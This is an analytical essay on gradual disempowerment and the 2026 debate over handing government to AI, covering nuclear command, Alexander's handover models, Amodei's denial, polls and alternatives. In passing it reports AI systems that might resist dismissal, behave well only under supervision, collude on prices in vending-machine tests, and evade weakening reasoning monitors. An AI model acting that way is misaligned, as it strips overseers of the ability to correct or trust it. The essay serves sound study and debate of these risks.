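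Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the discussion of Critch's story, was more hopeful. By his 2021 figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together produced more than $54 trillion of a world economy of about $130 trillion. He argued that governments that regulate companies for much less serious reasons would surely act to prevent their own deaths, and that there are few enough of them to negotiate. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that cultures would race to give up control of their technology this century, ending in extinction. Shulman's argument is convincing for a danger that everyone can see, but less so for relative disempowerment, in which the economy grows every year and no government faces an emergency.

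### Nuclear command

Nuclear states have kept people involved in the decision to launch nuclear weapons for decades, even though one would expect it to be among the first decisions that competition forces people to give up. A ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can take less than half as long. A leader might have only a few minutes to decide whether to respond before the missiles land.

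On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported it as a false alarm. Like Slemon in 1960, he used information that wasn't built into the system. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm, so the world may have been further from war than popular accounts suggest.

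The Soviet Union did automate part of the process. Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985, was meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. Its details are secret, but by most accounts the leadership had to activate it during a crisis. It then checked for signs of nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the high command. If it found both, a few officers in a deep bunker could send up rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and reportedly rejected it. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

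Perimeter shows that delegation can give people more time. If leaders know that their country can retaliate after their deaths, they have less reason to launch in response to a warning that may be false. Submarines serve the same purpose more simply, because an enemy can't easily find and destroy them in a first strike.

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments. The Lima statement is short and has no means of verification, but it shows that rivals can agree to limit automation in the field where a few seconds might seem to matter most.

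Several features of nuclear weapons make this agreement easier than it would be elsewhere. A country that can retaliate after an attack gains little by deciding faster. A mistaken launch could destroy the country that made it, so each side has a selfish reason for caution. Launch decisions are so rare that automating them would save almost no labour. Only nine countries have to agree.

A bank that automates its lending has none of these reasons to hold back. It saves money every day, it can tolerate some mistakes, and other people bear part of the harm. Drones are more like automated lending than nuclear weapons, because commanders use them constantly, and an operator who waits for approval may lose the drone. The nuclear example therefore generalises best to rare decisions with disastrous consequences, such as shutting down a national power grid. It is good evidence that competition doesn't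 always force people to delegate, but we can infer little from it about the millions of routine decisions that the gradual scenarios depend on.

Even in nuclear command, the pledges cover only the final decision. AI could still interpret the sensor data, estimate the enemy's intentions and draw up the options. In Critch's "Flash War", a false alarm leads to annihilation whether the system retaliates automatically or officers have public orders to retaliate when it reports an attack. A person who can only confirm the machine's report adds little protection. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military systems could shrink in steps too small to notice, and proposes tracking it over long periods. One way to do this would be to measure how often officers reject false alarms in exercises, and whether that rate falls as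 they rely more on AI.

### Whether people could reverse the process

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible. Christiano gave one reason in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He compared mass delegation to hiring 100 billion employees who together are much more powerful than humanity. Dismissing them would be difficult because people would have no other way to get the work done, and because the employees could prevent it. The first obstacle is the one described by the old argument about dependence, applied to everything at once, and the second arises only if the AI resists.

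Davidson thinks a slow process is easier to correct than a coup, because people will understand it better once it has begun and will have capable AI to help them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will progress without interruption. A chip shortage, a war or a public backlash could stop it for years, which might give people time to rebuild what they had lost. These objections are reasonable, but they assume that people will still have the means and the motive to change course. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* imagines a board that overrules its AI's strategy and then sees the company's share price collapse. Few boards would persist after that, even though they would be legally free to.

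Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when no realistic way to restore people's influence remains, so irreversibility has to be checked in each case. For example, a country that has automated its tax office can ask whether the law still allows it to go back, whether anyone else could do the work, and whether voters could force a change.

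Skills may be the hardest of these to restore. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models them by assuming that learning requires some existing ability and practice, and that unused abilities fade. In this model, people keep their skills until AI reaches a critical level of capability, about 0.85 on the model's scale, and then lose them abruptly. Doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of the ability, and occasional AI failures help because they force people to practise.

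A simpler equation shows why recovery would be slow. Suppose h is a workforce's skill, from 0 to 1, and that with full practice it recovers at a rate of

dh/dt = 0.5h(1 − h) per year.

A workforce that has fallen to 20% of full skill gets back to 50% in just under three years. One that has fallen to 1% needs about nine years, because so few experienced people are left to teach the others. Both figures depend on the assumed rate, and real occupations will differ. But few companies could wait nine years for their staff to relearn their jobs, and a government facing an election every four or five years would be unlikely to try.

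## Whether to hand government itself to AI

In the gradual scenarios, nobody decides to give up control. A government could also put AI in charge on purpose, and then people would at least have a decision to argue about. People argued about this idea a good deal in the autumn of 2026, but it is older than the AI systems they had in mind.

### Goertzel's Nanny AI

In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* whether humanity should build a global "AI Nanny". Goertzel feared that new technologies would let small groups do enormous damage. He also feared that someone would create superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task) before anyone knew how to do so safely. The AI Nanny was meant to hold off both dangers. It would be somewhat, but not vastly, more intelligent than people, and it would have access to worldwide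 surveillance and control a great many robots.

Goertzel proposed giving the AI a fixed set of goals. It should help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods, and stop anyone from developing technology that threatened this work. It should strongly resist changing its own goals, raising its own intelligence quickly, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to give control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

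The Nanny AI would therefore be a temporary caretaker, but power would not return to people when its term ended. The rule about majorities is a kind of consent, except that the AI itself would have to predict people's objections. Surveillance good enough to find a hidden weapons laboratory would also find anyone planning to switch the AI off. Goertzel thought the idea deserved serious study but did not claim to have shown that it was right.

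### Alexander's five versions of AI rule

Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten is widely read in Silicon Valley, made the best-known recent case for handover in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026). According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the dispute, Alexander separates two views that critics tend to confuse. Successionists think AI should replace people as rulers of the Earth, even at people's expense. Handoverists put human interests first but think that putting aligned AI in control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds the second view plausible.

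One defense of that view treats the state as a service provider. On this account, a government exists to keep people safe, settle their disputes and maintain their roads and schools, and people should want whichever provider does this best. Few people want a say in how the water company runs its pumps, as long as the water is clean.

The comparison works for pumps but leaves out a lot of what states do. A customer who dislikes one shop can go to another, but a state can imprison people who refuse its services, and its own courts decide whether it treated them fairly. A state also has to decide what counts as good service. Parents who all want good schools may disagree about what the schools should teach, and a more efficient provider cannot settle that disagreement.

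Parekh lists Alexander's five versions in order, from limited to total AI rule. Their names draw on familiar political models:

| Version | What the name refers to |
|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | The Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Atatürk's secular republic and several times removed elected governments |
| President Claude | A head of government, with Anthropic's AI model in the post |
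| Parliament of Angels | A legislature, presumably of benevolent AI systems |
| Night Watchman | The "night-watchman state" of political theory, which protects people from violence, theft and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone |
| God | A ruler with no limits on what it may decide |

In the last version, Alexander supposes that people have built a godlike AI and are convinced that it is fully aligned. They could then simply ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reads Alexander as preferring this version, but says she may have misread him.

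How much an AI may decide is a separate question from whether people can take the power back. Electing a President Claude for a fixed term would be a very broad delegation, because it would have wide powers but voters could remove it at the next election. An AI night watchman that commanded every police force and answered to nobody would have a narrower job, but installing it would be a handover because people could never dismiss it.

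### The conditions in "AI 2040: Plan A"

Teslo regards *AI 2040: Plan A* as the most concrete account of a handover. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which also produced the *AI 2027* scenario. Plan A is Alexander's name for a global pause in AI development, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, says he still supports one. A handover would therefore come after a pause, which would give researchers time to work on alignment. People would also have to satisfy themselves that the AI was aligned, as Alexander requires for his godlike AI.

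The order matters, as comparing Plan A with what Alexander calls Plan C shows. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). The more careful companies would build powerful AI as fast as they could, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. The AI that gained power would be whatever the leading company had when its time ran out, whereas under Plan A people could in principle wait for something better.

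Preparing for superintelligence could be a waste if it does not arrive. Alexander wrote that if the 2040s bring only a few clever inventions, he is "wrong about everything" and none of this matters much. A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked what would be lost if he were wrong in that way, but was inclined to agree that preparing too much would be the better mistake.

Both conditions concern safety, and meeting them would not give AI permission to govern. Citizens whose governments sign a treaty to slow AI down have not agreed to be ruled by it. The second condition also depends on who judges whether the AI is aligned. If the developers and a few governments decide, they will be under great pressure to say yes, because everyone will have been waiting years for the benefits.

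### Teslo, Ball and OpenAI against handover

An employee of a large AI company told Teslo, a scientist and writer, that he did not prefer permanent rule by a benevolent AI but could not see where else humanity would go. She objects that people would be well cared for but would no longer direct their own civilisation. She cannot see what democracy would mean under such rule, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it.

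Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, made a similar argument in a lecture at Harvard in October. He said the AI industry had largely accepted that AI would take more and more control of companies and governing bodies, and that it had done so because people "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they thought it was good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). On 18 November OpenAI published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were Ball's own.

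A silent consensus is hard to prove or disprove, since hardly anyone states it. The alignment researcher Jan Leike publicly denied sharing it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Being Against Handoverism*). But Ball identifies a real danger, because believing that nobody can prevent something discourages the people best placed to prevent it. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Teslo recalled telling a reporter that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel they cannot stop on their own.

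On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman joined the argument on behalf of OpenAI. The company's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026) quotes its two proposals: the limits would evolve over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

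OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A more capable model has a lower perplexity.

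Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair criticism of the first principle, because a limit that evolves may rise whenever a company is ready to exceed it. It is too harsh on the second, which could be demanding if someone other than the developer judged the safeguards. The proposal also limits a model's capability but not its authority. A government could put a model well within the limit in charge of its courts and police, and the model's perplexity would stay the same.

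### The Axios story and Amodei's denial

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that, according to people familiar with internal discussions, some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She connected this view with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and quoted executives at rival companies who opposed it. Alexandr Wang of Meta had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

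Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its story. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei rejects letting AI govern society but distinguishes this from letting it complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Amodei compared government by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were more efficient.

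People then disagreed about whether Amodei's earlier remarks fitted this distinction. Mills had collected several:

- In February 2026 he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" society would want to turn decisions over to AI.
- The same month he said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.
- In 2024 he said that AI systems might lead research groups and give people orders.
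- In an essay that year, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people, perhaps on the basis of human values.

He had also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

The first remark fits his distinction easily. Autonomous weapons and AI-led laboratories are harder to classify, but an elected government could still decide whether to have them. The economy in the essay is the hardest case, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, though Amodei presented it as one possibility and did not recommend it. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from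 more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. On the remarks that Mills collected, Mowshowitz has the better case about Amodei himself. His colleagues' views are a separate matter, and according to Parekh, the co-founder Tom Brown has spoken of expecting a "handoff".

Both sides also had commercial interests. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei accuses rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for repeating slogans about human control without making different products. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", but OpenAI sells agents that do more and more work on their own.

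The distinction between governing and completing a task has an unresolved weakness. Auditing a tax return, deciding a benefit claim and scheduling a court case are all tasks. If AI completes all such tasks from beginning to end, it does most of what a government does, although nobody has handed it the government, and this would be gradual disempowerment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, warns of the same possibility. His biggest fear is that within five to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science, because "the systems that control the world are way beyond our understanding". Amodei does name one task, building the next generation of AI, that people should not leave to AI without proper supervision.

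### Better results and the self-driving car

The main argument for handing government to AI is that people would be better off. Supporters argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases and prevent disasters better than anyone, keeping control from it becomes irrational or even unethical. It would be unfair to compare AI with an ideal democracy, because real governments start wars, let preventable famines happen and, as in Robodebt, pursue citizens for money they do not owe.

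Most of the promised benefits of AI do not require it to govern. An AI can design a cancer drug while people decide whether to approve it and who pays for it. The argument for handing over government has to rest on cases where human control itself prevents the good result, such as a treaty that leaders cannot agree on or a long-term investment that voters keep rejecting.

Some critics doubt that AI could run a state much better. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that artificial general intelligence does not promise a truly post-human bureaucracy. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, an interview with Hedges (2026), the historian Jill Lepore discusses the links between today's technology leaders and the early twentieth-century technocracy movement, which had a similar hope of replacing politicians with engineers.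 Those engineers would have faced disagreement about both what the state should achieve and how.

Supporters often compare government to driving. They argue that when statistics show self-driving cars are safer, people should drive less, and that the same should apply to other decisions. This argument depends on having the statistics. Researchers at RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as American drivers. Companies can collect that many miles because they can use many cars and continue testing after a bad crash.

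Countries are much scarcer. Suppose AI governed all 195 of them for ten years without a disaster. By the same method, 1,950 country-years would only rule out a disaster rate above one in

1,950 ÷ 3 = 650 country-years,

which is still compatible with a disaster somewhere in the world about every three years. And to collect even this much evidence, people would already have had to hand over every country.

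A self-driving car goes where its passengers ask. Comparing AI government to such a car is a good argument for delegating work whose goals nearly everyone agrees on, such as running a water treatment plant. The comparison gives little support to letting AI decide whether a country should have higher taxes or a larger army, because people disagree about those goals.

### Consent and self-government

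Even if AI would govern better, that wouldn't necessarily entitle it to power. To anyone who claims power on the grounds of superior knowledge, the philosopher David Estlund replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a doctor may know exactly which treatment a patient needs but still has to ask before giving it.

A supporter of handover can reply that people might consent to it. An AI government approved by a large majority in a fair referendum would start with a better claim to rule than many governments have had. But the people who voted no would have nowhere to go, especially if the AI governed the whole world, and people born later would never have voted at all. An ordinary constitution also binds people who never voted for it, but they can amend it. Consent to a permanent government is therefore weaker than consent that must be renewed. The referendum would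 also have to take place before voters relied on the AI, or on the company that built it, for most of what they knew about the choice.

A second objection is that people benefit from governing themselves, whatever the results. In 1861, John Stuart Mill argued that people would become passive even under a perfectly wise and kind despot, because they would have no reason to think about public affairs if their thoughts changed nothing. Elon Musk expects people to live "like pet Labradors", a cruder description of the same condition. Others object on religious grounds. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to people, "not to robots, not to agents".

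The usual reply to Mill's objection is that hardly anyone governs now. Political scientists estimated that the average American voter in 2008 had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the presidential election. Someone who lost that chance and gained good hospitals might reasonably feel better off. But 130 million voters together can dismiss politicians, who behave differently because of it. People also govern themselves in smaller bodies, such as school boards and trade unions, where one person can matter a great deal. A night-watchman AI might leave those bodies alone, so Mill's objection is stronger against proposals in which AI runs everything.

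How much self-government is worth depends partly on one's values. Amodei implies that it has some value apart from its results when he says that people should sometimes stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, and again in his comparison with autocracy. Someone who cares only about results would have to disagree with him on both points.

### Verification and irreversibility

Alexander's argument for a godlike AI applies only if people have established that the AI is aligned. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. According to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026), Pachocki also conceded that reading models' written reasoning, one of OpenAI's main safety methods, was becoming less reliable.

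This does not refute Alexander, who could answer that people should wait until the condition is met. But the King Lear problem, that good behaviour under supervision may not last once supervision ends, suggests they could wait a very long time without knowing whether it has been met. Democracies limit politicians' powers and terms of office, which gives some protection even though, as supporters can fairly say, nobody can verify a politician's character either. An AI no longer bound by such limits would have to meet a standard of proof that no human ruler has met.

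A rough calculation shows how much depends on being able to reverse the decision. Suppose an AI government has a 95% chance of being good, worth 10 points a decade compared with human government, and a 5% chance of being bad, which costs 100 points a decade. Over a century, a permanent handover is worth on average

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 points.

If people can dismiss a bad AI after its first decade and return to human government, the average is

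0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90 points.

With a 10% chance of a bad AI, the value of a permanent handover falls to −10 points, while a reversible one is still worth 80. The numbers are invented, but uncertainty about alignment matters much more when nobody can undo the handover.

Supporters have two replies. The first is that an aligned AI would give power back if people asked. That may well be true, but it would let people recover power only from a good AI, and they also need to be able to recover it from a bad one. The second is that permanence can protect people from one another. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish its basic democratic principles, because voters and politicians once did great harm. But that clause permanently limits whoever governs without appointing a permanent ruler, and a country could use the same kind of limit to guard against AI as well as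 people.

### Who would build the ruler

Somebody has to train the AI and write its goals. Buterin objects to plan C because, he argues, well-meaning companies end up with the same policy as those that openly want to dominate. Both say that powerful AI is dangerous, that they are the right people to have it, and that they must therefore build it first.

Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, shares Kulveit and colleagues' worry that a state which relies on machines for policing and data centres for revenue will no longer need its people's cooperation, even if they still vote. He proposes a balance of power in which no company or small group can dominate the rest. He does not want to spread power as widely as possible, because then any malicious person could do great harm.

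The risk of concentrated power is also an argument for some handovers. If superintelligence does whatever its owner wants, the owner could become a dictator, and an AI that refused to serve any one person might be safer. This is the best reason to prefer an AI with its own commitments to one that only obeys. But the people who train the AI choose those commitments, and outsiders cannot yet check whether it has the ones they announced. A claim that an AI serves everybody would be credible only if several countries, including rivals, had watched how it was made.

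In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) warned about power being held by a few and proposed putting AI into everyone's hands instead. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he does not mention a third possibility, many competing providers. If billions of people get AI through one company, that company can change what the AI will do for all of them at once.

### What polls have asked

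The most direct polls come from IE University in Spain. In 2019 it asked about 2,500 adults in eight European countries whether they would let an AI make important decisions about running their country, and 25% were somewhat or totally in favour. In 2021 it asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about cutting the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Among the Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 60% of Americans and 69% of British respondents were opposed.

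Europeans probably did not change their minds that much in two years. The second question was about replacing only some politicians, and many people would like fewer politicians regardless of who took the seats. With about 250 people per country, each national figure could also be off by six percentage points. Neither question mentioned permanence or superintelligence, and both predate ChatGPT. Williams calls handover extremely unpopular with the public. That may be true in 2026, but general opposition to AI does not show how many people oppose handover. The Reuters/Ipsos poll that Castro cites, for example, found that 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community.

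Surveys of AI researchers have asked about losing control more than about giving it up. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences and journals, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some of them how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI was to cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%. Because the question grouped permanent disempowerment with extinction, the answers don't show whether anyone would welcome a milder form of disempowerment. In the same survey, 73% expressed substantial or extreme concern about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

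The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. The experts were about as likely as the public to want more control over how AI is used in their own lives (57% versus 55%).

Teslo estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism. This is her impression, not a poll result, and she published it about three weeks after moving to San Francisco. Williams repeats the figure as the share who support handover, which is a stronger claim, because Teslo's figure includes people who are merely resigned to it. Teslo thinks the share is higher among people in core roles at AI companies, but nobody has published a survey of them on this question.

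### Mandates, rivals, advisers and delay

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, dislikes the idea of handing government to AI, but he also disagrees with most of its opponents. He thinks every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligence, either involves something worse or is too unstable to last. In his view, most AI companies know that handover is unwanted but have no better plan, so they talk vaguely about democracy and hope wiser AI will help them work something out.

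This is a serious objection, because an arrangement that people prefer is of little use if it collapses into a handover a few years later. Four proposals fall between human government as it is now and permanent AI rule:

| Proposal | Who has the last word | How it could collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Revocable mandate | People, whenever the mandate comes up for renewal | Nobody else can do the work any more |
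| Several competing AIs | No single system | The AIs share a flaw or cooperate against people |
| AI advisers | Human officials | Officials approve whatever the AI recommends |
| Slower development | People, for as long as the limit lasts | One company or country breaks the limit |

A revocable mandate would give AI wide powers for a fixed term. A comment in *rohinmshah's Shortform*, an online discussion thread, gives the example of founders who hire capable new staff for their charity. The founders want to stay in control until they choose to retire, after which they want the charity to carry on their work better than they could and to look after them. They fail if the staff push them out or the charity's culture changes before they notice. The comparison shows why people might eventually want a handover, but retirement is the one step the founders cannot reverse. To keep a mandate revocable,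 a country would have to keep enough trained officials to run essential services and occasionally have them do it. It would also have to keep the police, the courts and the data centres' power supply outside the AI's control. This costs money every year and appears wasteful as long as the AI does well.

Parekh prefers billions of AIs, working for billions of people, to one or two in charge, and Ball also favors a balance of power. Suppose five AIs share power and each has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If their faults are independent, the chance that a majority are misaligned is just under 1%. If they were all trained the same way and share the same faults, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single AI. Independent AIs could also collude, as models did when they fixed prices in the vending machine tests. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, whose proposal Mowshowitz discusses, would use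 monitoring to keep people in control and would keep aligned AIs far enough ahead to contain the others. Barak accepts that this will fail on the present path.

Making AI an adviser keeps legal authority with people. OpenAI's leaders seem to have something like this in mind when they write that "a key long-term role for people will be deciding what is worth doing", in a post quoted by The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. But an adviser that writes the options largely determines the choice, as Weizenbaum's policy makers found with much simpler programs. Ministers could consult AIs trained by different suppliers, and auditors could publish how often ministers rejected the advice and what happened when they did. Ball adds that AI actions that put people's safety or property at stake should be traceable to a responsible person or organisation.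 That would prevent officials from blaming the machine, but it would not ensure that they understood it.

Slower development would mainly give people more time to choose a way to govern. OpenAI and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agree more about this than their public quarrel suggests. OpenAI wants an international body that could slow AI down, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that Amodei has published a five-part plan for legislation in an essay about pacing frontier AI development. The evaluation group Apollo Research wants governments to require reports on how far AI companies have automated their own research, so that governments would at least notice if a company handed that research over to AI.

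The obvious weakness is that a careful company may stop while the others carry on. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a pause that is easier to defend, in which one leading company would stop training more capable models, move its researchers to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals did not follow. The company would lose some of its lead but would not have to give up the race for good. Irving admits that companies are not used to acting on the ambiguous evidence they would have about their rivals' intentions. Barak's plan also needs a cap on the speed of progress, and he does not know a good way to set or enforce one. If countries did agree on a cap, they would have to monitor data centres much as they monitor nuclear sites, and for longer than any government that signed the agreement is likely to last.
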